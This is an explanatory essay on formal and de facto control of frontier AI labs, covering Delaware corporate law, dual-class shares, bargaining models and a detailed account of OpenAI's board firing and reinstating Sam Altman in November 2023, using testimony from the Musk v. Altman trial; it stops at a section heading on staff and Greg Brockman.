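# Who really controls a frontier AI company: the evidence from governance crises

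## What does it mean to control an AI company, and what can a crisis show?

Control of a company is the power to decide who leads it and what it does. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Control of a frontier lab includes deciding whether a new model goes on sale and when work on it stops. Formal control is the legal right to make such decisions, and it comes from statute, the company's own documents, shares or contracts. De facto control is the ability to get one's way when others object, with or without that legal right.

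The same people usually have both the legal power to make a company's decisions and the practical power to carry them out, so there is no need to distinguish the two. Different people may hold them in a governance crisis, an open conflict over who leads a company or what it may do, in which at least one party uses or threatens to use its power. The best-known case in AI is the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal power to fire him, but he was back within days.

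### Who can remove a chief executive

A corporation's founding document is its charter. Its bylaws, which rank below the charter, regulate meetings, offices and procedure. The commercial companies of OpenAI and Anthropic both fall under the law of Delaware, the US state where many large American companies are incorporated. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation's business, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Directors decide by majority vote and normally choose the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time, with or without a reason.

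A shareholder majority that wants a new chief executive therefore has to go through the board. John Gorman, who could vote a majority of both classes of stock in Westech Capital, a financial company, rewrote the bylaws so that shareholders could dismiss officers directly. He then dismissed the chief executive and elected himself to the post. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, the Delaware judge Noble (2015) struck down the bylaw, reasoning that deciding who runs the company is a substantive business decision and that it is hard to see how a board without that power could set a long-term strategy. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's commentary on the case, adds that if the charter or a voting agreement also limits a controlling owner's ability to replace directors, the officers are effectively safe from direct removal by that owner.

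Charters can change much of this. A charter may give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and only that class can remove them without cause. It may also give some directors more votes than others. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove them only for cause. Anthropic uses this freedom heavily. Its filing to go public lists five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

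Founders more often rely on supervoting shares, whose voting power far exceeds their part of the company's value. *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026) reports that these shares typically carry ten or twenty votes each and names Meta and Alphabet among the companies that use them. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of all shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder wins any vote once 10*f* exceeds 1 − *f*, which happens just above one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 percent. With twenty votes each, about 4.8 percent is enough.

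Even in such companies the board typically keeps the formal authority to remove a chief executive, as a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle pointed out. A founder is protected by being able to replace the directors who try. The board of SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI in February 2026, lacks even that authority. Fortune (2026) found in the company's filed charter that only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, or from the board. Shortly before the company's planned listing in June, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put Musk's voting power at more than 82 percent. Three officials responsible for public pension money, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), had objected in their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that such a rule would make Musk "unfireable without his own consent". Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026),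 in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, warn that he could sell any part of his stake without weakening his control.

Two other legal forms matter for AI because they are supposed to protect a purpose other than profit. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

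The public benefit corporation form frees directors more than it binds them. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on a rescue financing that could have raised two lenders' stake in a student-loan company from about 25 to about 85 percent. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for shareholders when control changes hands. The court held that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the ruling as the first written decision on the question. The board of an AI lab with this form could therefore reject the highest bidder for the sake of the lab's purpose, provided the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

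Outsiders cannot make a public benefit corporation pursue its public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people whom that purpose would benefit, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance it against profit. Those suing must together own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private lab worth $500 billion, 2 percent is worth roughly $10 billion, so going public would allow many more shareholders to sue.

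The other form is the nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and when it controls a commercial company, that company's investors may have no vote on who directs it. This was the case at OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and investors could not vote the directors out, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. (Since a restructuring in October 2025, the parent has been the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors.) Investors still had power that a chart of voting rights would not show. According to Confino, they could try to withhold future funding, and Microsoft could withhold the computing on which OpenAI's technology ran.

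### Why a legal right may not be enough

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority if a subordinate is better informed. In the paper's model, a superior learns the merits of the possible projects with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns them with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests overlap enough, because she might choose something worse herself. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. When a lab's board votes on releasing a model, *E* is small if the directors work part-time and see only the test results that management shows them,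 so the chief executive in effect decides. Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate, and a lab racing its rivals faces a lot of both.

That explains why boards approve so much, but not why a board that overrules its chief executive might have to back down, since in the model a superior who knows what she wants gets it. Ownership of assets is part of the answer. No contract covers every eventuality, and *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights of control, which are all the rights over an asset that the owner has not given away by contract. In its example, a publisher has paid for a fixed number of copies and then wants another print run. The owner of the press decides whether to print it, and gets a larger part of the gain because he can refuse if talks fail. A lab is in the publisher's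 position towards its compute provider, the company that supplies the chips or data centers on which it trains and runs its models. If a training run needs twice the computing in the contract, the provider, as owner of the machines, can refuse. Hart's later lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, adds that splitting such rights among several owners is sometimes more efficient. They are already split at a lab that rents its computing, and no one holds such rights over its researchers.

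For people, the more useful idea comes from the sociologist Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which treats power as part of a relation between two parties. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A lab depends on its senior researchers to the extent that it needs their work and cannot hire substitutes. They depend on the lab for pay, shares and computing, but less so once a rival offers them jobs. That offer is their outside option, meaning what they can get if they leave. Emerson also says that a weaker party can gain power by forming a coalition, because this takes away the stronger party's alternatives. A lab can replace one researcher, but if most of them act together, it has no other group to turn to.

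### When a threat works

We can judge any threat to walk away, switch something off or withhold something by how much each side depends on the other. The threat is credible if the party making it would lose less by carrying it out than by giving in. It works if the opponent would lose more from the threat being carried out than from conceding.

Suppose a lab's board withdraws a product it considers unsafe, and the hundred engineers who built it threaten to resign unless the board restores it. The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The engineers' cost of leaving is what they would forfeit minus what a rival would pay them. Their cost of giving in is what they would lose if they stayed and the product remained off the market. The board's cost of conceding is the value it puts on the harm the product might do.

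| Situation | Engineers' cost of leaving | Engineers' cost of giving in | Lab's loss if they leave | Board's cost of conceding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival offers them all jobs | 50 | 80 | 600 | 400 | Board restores the product |
| No rival is hiring | 300 | 80 | 600 | 400 | Threat is not credible; decision stands |
| Lab can find replacements in weeks | 50 | 80 | 100 | 400 | Engineers leave; decision stands |
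| Board sees a much graver danger | 50 | 80 | 600 | 900 | Engineers leave; decision stands |

The board's legal right is identical in every row. So is the engineers' anger, if 80 is a fair measure of it.

Both halves of the test also depend on what each side believes. If the board in the first row thinks there is only an even chance that the engineers will leave, it expects to lose 300 by holding firm and 400 by conceding, so it holds firm. The engineers, who really do lose less by leaving, then leave. The lab loses 600 instead of the 400 it would have lost by conceding, and the engineers lose 50 that they could have kept. A fair number of open fights may start with this kind of misjudgment.

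The loss in the fourth column falls on the lab, but the directors make the decision, and they may not weigh that loss as the lab's investors would. A nonprofit's director with no shares and a duty to a mission might accept the ruin of the company, unless they think the mission needs a working company. Estimating the board's side of the test therefore takes some knowledge of what the directors care about, which outsiders often have to guess.

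### Crises as evidence

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes one thing and leaves much else alone, so comparing before and after can show the effect of that change. A governance crisis partly resembles this. The charter, the share register and most of the people stay the same from one week to the next, but somebody refuses a demand. Power in Emerson's sense is visible only when one party resists what another demands. If a board has approved a hundred proposals in a row, an observer can't tell from that record whether it would have approved anything or agreed with every proposal.

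The comparison is loose, though. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and few have had public fights over control. A few cases are enough to refute a general claim, such as that whoever holds the legal right prevails, but not to estimate how often staff beat boards. Crises also don't occur at random. Boards move against chief executives when trust has already gone, and the side that moves first chooses when to act, so the outcome may depend as much on timing or preparation as on any lasting balance of power.

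Some conflicts leave no public trace. If a chief executive drops a plan after one telephone call from a large investor, the investor has exercised a great deal of power, but no outsider will count the case. Evidence from open fights will therefore tend to understate the power of people who can get their way in private.

Parties who expect to lose mostly don't start a fight, which may be the worst of these problems. As a result, the fights that do occur over-represent even matches and miscalculations. The absence of a fight is also hard to interpret. If nobody ever tries to remove a founder with four fifths of the votes, the founder probably has almost complete control, but there is no crisis to prove it. A board that seldom overrules management could be weak or merely selective, because in Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters.

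Evidence from a crisis also goes out of date. The losing party will look for a second supplier, rewrite the charter or use better contracts to keep its staff, so the next dispute will begin under different conditions.

With so few cases, comparison depends on collecting the same facts about each one:

- Who had the formal right to decide, and which law, document or contract gave it to them.
- Who opposed its use. People who objected in public but took no risk belong in a separate column from those who put a job or an investment at stake.
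- What the opponents could withhold, whether work, money, computing, votes or a government's permission.
- How fast the other side could have replaced it. A lab with a year's cash in the bank can wait out an investor; if its only data center shuts it out, it may have hours.
- Who gave way, and on which points. A chief executive may win back the job and lose a seat on the board, and a record that shows only a winner would miss half of that outcome.

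## What happened when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research center on security and technology. Investors could not vote the directors out. Any four directors could dismiss Altman, and on November 17 four did. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

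Much of the evidence about the days around the firing comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over a different dispute. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. The trial lasted three weeks in spring 2026. Jurors heard from Altman, Brockman, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among others, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The witnesses were under oath, but nearly all of them had interests that could have biased their testimony. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Nadella led a company that Musk was also suing. Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI and thinks it is probably paying his lawyers. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer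 in 2023, now runs a competing company.

### How four directors came to agree

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures had left the board with such a majority, four members to two. Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted against the removal, so if any of the other four had joined them, the vote would have been tied 3–3.

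Both sides understood how much depended on who sat on the board. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes Toner's deposition about an April 2023 email in which Altman proposed to the directors that D'Angelo step down because Quora had a product built on several labs' models, including OpenAI's. The directors had already agreed that the only disqualifying conflict was close involvement with a company training rival frontier models, and Quora trained none. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "sort of searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to take oversight seriously. The board also deadlocked over new members. Several candidates were specialists in AI safety, while Altman, as Toner remembered it, generally proposed people from commercial startups. Then in October Toner co-wrote a paper that criticized OpenAI and, in Sutskever's recollection,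 praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but a month later he voted with her to fire Altman.

McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had counted against Altman, four of them about safety. He delayed adding a safety expert to the board. He told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviews risky models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. He did not disclose that GPT-4 was tested in India without that body's review. He also claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, asked about that claim in her own deposition, said she did not believe he was telling the truth. In the other two incidents, he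 launched ChatGPT without telling the board first and falsely said that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Toner testified that no single act led to the firing. Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and a second memo about Brockman. Most of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the first memo in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

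Sutskever verified very little of his memo. In one passage he wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not check with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose alleged opinion was at the center of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He suggested in the memo people the directors might want to interview, but did not remember the directors discussing such interviews. He has not withdrawn the accusations, and told the lawyers that no later facts had changed his view. But he now says that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation".

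### November 17 to 22, 2023

The four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on Thursday, November 16, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told him on a video call the next day. In the statement OpenAI (2023) then published, the board gave only one reason, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered its work. The directors gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though he was supposed to stay at the company and report to her. He quit that same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

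Altman and Brockman were soon telephoning employees. McCauley testified in a deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026) that the directors heard the two were telling staff "There's been an evil coup". OpenAI's executives met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, recalled her replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, and saying so even more directly than that.

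Sutskever testified that on Saturday the board considered a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and have Anthropic take over the leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who help lead Anthropic. They sounded excited but raised practical obstacles, and the proposal was dropped very quickly. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but that none of the other directors objected and Toner seemed the most supportive. This account rests on his memory alone, nearly two years later, and he was not quite certain of the day. If he is right, the directors were considering putting another company's leaders in charge the day after they had appointed Murati.

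The directors were also bargaining with Altman. On Sunday he texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new configuration, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. The directors had chosen Murati to replace Altman, but she was using the job to bring him back. She had meanwhile rehired him, and D'Angelo knew it. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked how things were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad". The directors had explained their reasons to her again and wanted another chief executive in place that night.

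The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who held the post from November 19 to 21, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. In a statement that Sunday, the board called its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". The directors added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This explanation was somewhat fuller than Friday's, but it still described no incident that employees could evaluate.

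Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Lightcap estimated in a text to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join the new Microsoft unit. Murati's name came first on the letter, although she had expected little from it and had told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But by early Monday, November 20, she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign", because Sutskever had signed too.

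OpenAI reached a deal with Altman on Tuesday and announced it late that night in California, when it was already November 22 on the East Coast. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. Bret Taylor, a software entrepreneur, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo on a new three-person board.

### The text thread of November 21

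While Altman negotiated his return, he also asked Microsoft's leaders who should sit on OpenAI's board. He did so in a thread with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, which GeekWire described after the court released a version with the names restored. Microsoft had no formal say in choosing the board, but the four men went through candidates much as a nominating committee would.

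| Candidate | Background | Response in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Scott: "strong, strong no" |
| Bing Gordon | Video-game executive, former Amazon director | Scott proposed him; Nadella pointed to his Amazon ties |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella proposed her |
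| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella proposed her |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television | Smith proposed her as "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith proposed her; Scott agreed |

Scott added six more names, mostly current or former technology executives, and jokingly suggested that he could leave Microsoft for six months and take a seat himself. Nadella gave that a thumbs-down. By evening Altman had proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too risky a choice because he was "so mercurial". Altman also disliked the arrangement but said he would accept it to save the company, and asked "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

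On the witness stand, Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their links to Microsoft's AI competitors. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board did have that legal right, and the outcome partly supports his claim. None of the thirteen outsiders GeekWire names got a seat that week, although Desmond-Hellmann joined the board in 2024, and Summers got a seat over Smith's objection.

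In practice, though, Nadella was offering jobs to the whole staff, and if he had rejected the deal, Altman and the staff could have gone to Microsoft instead. The directors therefore had good reason to want a board that Microsoft would accept, whether or not anyone sent them the list. The thread is decent evidence that Altman acted as though he needed Microsoft's consent. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft chose the board, which is what Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to conclude.

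Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he suggested had experience in AI safety, which the old board had been looking for. Nadella said that he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors with "the right sort of maturity" so that it did not blow up. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in AI safety.

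### What the old board won, and the WilmerHale review

Altman did not regain his seat on the board, and neither did Brockman. D'Angelo, whom Altman had tried to remove in April, stayed on the board. The new board set up a special committee to investigate the events, and Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to do the work.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's conclusions on March 8, 2024. The law firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had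 acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that they had not expected the firing to destabilize the company.

The review found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. This was an odd standard, since a board can dismiss a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in him, and the review upheld the directors' right to do so. The same day, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat, ending his concession of the seat after about three and a half months.

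The finding on safety is harder to reconcile with the testimony. Four of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews or a safety expert for the board. The directors may have objected less to any particular model than to what Altman told them about its review, which would make their objection about trust. But the Deployment Safety Board existed to catch dangerous releases, and directors who cannot believe what they hear about it cannot tell whether a release was safe. OpenAI has not published a full report, the documents or the interviews, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale dealt with this. Sutskever's memo became public only through Musk's lawsuit, and when Sutskever was deposed, his lawyers had not handed over a separate memo about Brockman.

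Opinions differ on whether the committee was independent. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt Taylor or Summers, but said he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. McCauley had doubted Taylor from the start. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis, and she recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict of interest.

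### What the jury decided

On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk happened before the cut-off date for each of the three counts. The American Bazaar reports those dates as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022, and November 14, 2021.

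All three dates fall more than a year before the firing, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form and never reached Musk's allegations. Musk had asked for up to $134 billion and for the removal of Altman and Brockman. He called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

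### Did the board lack power, or waste it?

One reading of these events is that the directors had the power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because OpenAI could not function without people who preferred him to the board, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Sutskever and Murati are the best witnesses for this reading because they agreed with much of the case against Altman. Sutskever had recommended the firing. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified in court in May 2026 that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, meaning a desperate last attempt. He had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, which is some reason to doubt his explanation, though he denied having worried about them.

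Murati had complained to Altman in writing about his management as early as September 2022. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would very probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Neither she nor Sutskever can know that, because most of the staff who threatened to leave might have stayed. Both also have an interest in being seen as having saved OpenAI rather than abandoned the board. But their fear was shared and had an obvious basis, and it determined what they did.

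The other reading is that the directors had real power and lost it because they acted secretly, prepared poorly and gave an explanation too weak to persuade anyone. Nadella called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and testified that nobody ever gave him a specific reason for it. Sutskever was milder, but he also thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, although he had worked with them for eight years.

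The clearest failure concerned Murati, on whom the board's plan depended because she would have to run the company the next morning. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she never told her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner described Murati as waiting to see which way the wind blew and said, "She didn't realize that she was the wind." The complaint is fair, but it also amounts to an admission that four directors had staked the company on an ally whose support they had not secured.

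The four directors who fired Altman had a reason for secrecy, however. He had already tried to remove one of them and had discussed removing another, and they needed all four votes. An open inquiry would have given him weeks to change the board or win over Sutskever, who had wavered about Toner only a month earlier. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, so it is unclear what they would have learned by asking him. They could have discreetly interviewed more people, but each interview would have increased the chance of a leak. The memo had weaknesses and the board acted hastily partly because the directors depended on the person they were supposed to supervise.

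If a fuller explanation could have saved the board's decision, Murati and Sutskever would have had to present it to staff on Friday, before employees saw how many of their colleagues would leave. By Monday, Microsoft's offer was open and employees were signing the letter, so it was probably too late for any document to matter. Neither Murati nor Sutskever gave way for lack of information. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and by her own account the directors went through all their reasons with her on Sunday night, yet she still worked for Altman's return. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, changed sides within three days. Both were responding to what they expected several hundred colleagues to do, and those colleagues had little more to go on than one sentence about candor and what Altman and Brockman told them by telephone.

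The final vote is also evidence that the board still had some power. After Altman and Brockman had gone, four directors remained, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have outvoted Sutskever and refused a deal. Toner had said that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and directors who all believed this would have been nearly impossible to threaten. They settled instead, and the terms roughly indicate how much power they had left. Altman had rejected one compromise on Sunday, but on Tuesday he accepted another that he disliked and that gave him no board seat.

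On this evidence, the board had enough power to dismiss Altman and bargain over his return, but probably not enough to run OpenAI without him while both its staff and Microsoft opposed the decision. Better preparation might have kept the staff and Microsoft from uniting against the board. The directors had not found out beforehand whether Murati would defend the decision or what Microsoft would do. Asking Murati would have been much safer than asking Microsoft, because she already knew about the complaints. If she had refused on Thursday, the directors could have looked for another interim chief executive before announcing anything. Because they learned her answer over the weekend, they had to look for one in the middle of the night.

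## Why could OpenAI's staff reverse the decision, and when does staff pressure fail?

By the evening of November 20, 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter to the board. They demanded that every director resign and that Altman return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The letter had no legal force, but Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute.

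### Why almost everyone signed

Brockman stresses employees' loyalty to Altman and himself. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, he describes employees streaming out of the office, canceling their Thanksgiving plans and packing into backyards to hear speeches. He says so many people tried to sign the petition that Google Docs crashed. Brockman is not a neutral witness, and the resignations of Jakub Pachocki and two others on the first night are better evidence of loyalty, because Microsoft had not yet offered anybody a job. The directors had also failed to win over executives or employees, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI.

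Fear that the company would collapse motivated at least Murati and Sutskever. It is harder to say how many others felt it, because people with other motives could also give it as a respectable reason for signing.

The financial motive is the best documented. OpenAI's employees were in the middle of a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's staff and earlier holders. The venture firm Thrive Capital was leading the deal, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by the Saturday after the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. On Monday, an article in Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had not yet wired the money and called the deal "as good as dead"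 without Altman. After he was reinstated, The Information reported that the sale was back on track.

It is less clear how much each signer stood to gain. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimates that an engineer with two years at OpenAI had about $8 million in profit participation units, OpenAI's substitute for shares, available to sell. But the investors planned to buy about $1 billion worth in total, or conceivably more. If the 770 current employees had been the only sellers and had sold equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. Former employees and other investors could sell too, so a typical signer probably expected less than that in cash, with the rest of their units unsold. That was still a lot of money for people whose base salaries typically started at $300,000, according to a Business Insider report cited by Best of AI.

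Some employees also signed because their colleagues were signing. Business Insider's sources described pressure to sign, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner agreed the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent replacement. TheZvi also says that if a large portion of the non-signers were gone six months later, they may have felt unwelcome or come to think the work harmful. Later departures can't show how much pressure there was in November, but an employee who feared being frozen out had a reason to sign whatever he thought of Altman.

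All these motives supported the same demand, and nobody had to choose between Altman and the money. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures which motive mattered most, or what the same employees would do if acting on principle put the value of their shares at risk.

### Why one departure makes the next more likely

The strength of both the financial motive and the fear of collapse depends on what other employees do. A simple hypothetical model illustrates this. Let *s* be the value of an employee's shares if everyone stays, *p* the fraction of staff who leave, and *m* the value of a new employer's offer. If the shares lose value in proportion to departures, staying is worth *s*(1 − *p*), so leaving is better once *p* exceeds 1 − *m*/*s*.

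If *s* is $1 million and *m* is $0.2 million, an employee does better by leaving only if more than 80 percent of the staff leave. If a rival's offer raises *m* to $0.8 million, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Everyone would still be richer if everyone stayed, since $1 million is more than either offer. But if each employee expects more than 20 percent of the others to accept the better offer, each does better by accepting it too, and everyone leaves.

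Microsoft's offer raised *m* for the whole staff at once. The letter affected *p*, because each new signature raised everyone's estimate of how many colleagues might leave. Employees also risked much less by signing than by leaving. They would lose nothing if the board gave in, and the risk of punishment shrank as the list grew, so not all 700 signers would necessarily have resigned.

Some employees later called the threat a bluff. Wccftech, relaying Business Insider, says most staff did not want to work for Microsoft, and according to Best of AI some doubted that Microsoft would keep its verbal promise to match their pay. So *m* was lower than it looked. But the threat was not empty, because someone who dislikes Microsoft may still prefer it to a company that most of their colleagues have left. The directors could find out how many felt that way only by letting the deadline pass.

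*Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) develops a fuller model based on bank runs. Employees privately learn how the firm is doing and compare their pay with what they could get elsewhere. If people who are hard to replace leave, the firm becomes less productive, the remaining employees' shares lose value, and some of them leave too. This can happen even to a healthy firm. The paper cites an industry study of more than 10 million workers in which one resignation from a team was associated with a 9 percent higher probability of further resignations, though a shared bad manager could explain part of that. Deposit insurance and a freeze on withdrawals can stop a bank run, but neither has an obvious counterpart for employees.

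Employers can use pay instead. Fixed pay keeps its value when colleagues leave, though a firm short of cash can't promise enough of it. Shares that employees forfeit if they leave also help. In the paper's example, a firm has 100 shares outstanding and promises 50 more to each of two workers if they stay long enough. If both stay, each owns 25 percent of the firm. If one leaves, the other's stake rises to 33 percent, which offsets some of the fall in the firm's value.

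We can apply the same rule to the invented figures. If the staff's forfeitable shares make up half the company, staying pays *s*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2), because the company's value is divided among fewer shares.

| Invented case | Shares if all stay ($m) | Value of leaving ($m) | Leaving is better once this fraction leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outside offer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Rival makes a strong offer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
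| Strong offer, but leavers forfeit their shares to the benefit of stayers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Weak offer, and staff have already sold half their shares | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |

The last row suggests that a tender offer keeps staff united mainly while it is pending. Once employees have the cash, they have less to lose if the company fails and can better afford to quit. According to Parameter, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares for $6.6 billion in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

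### How staff made Greg Brockman back down

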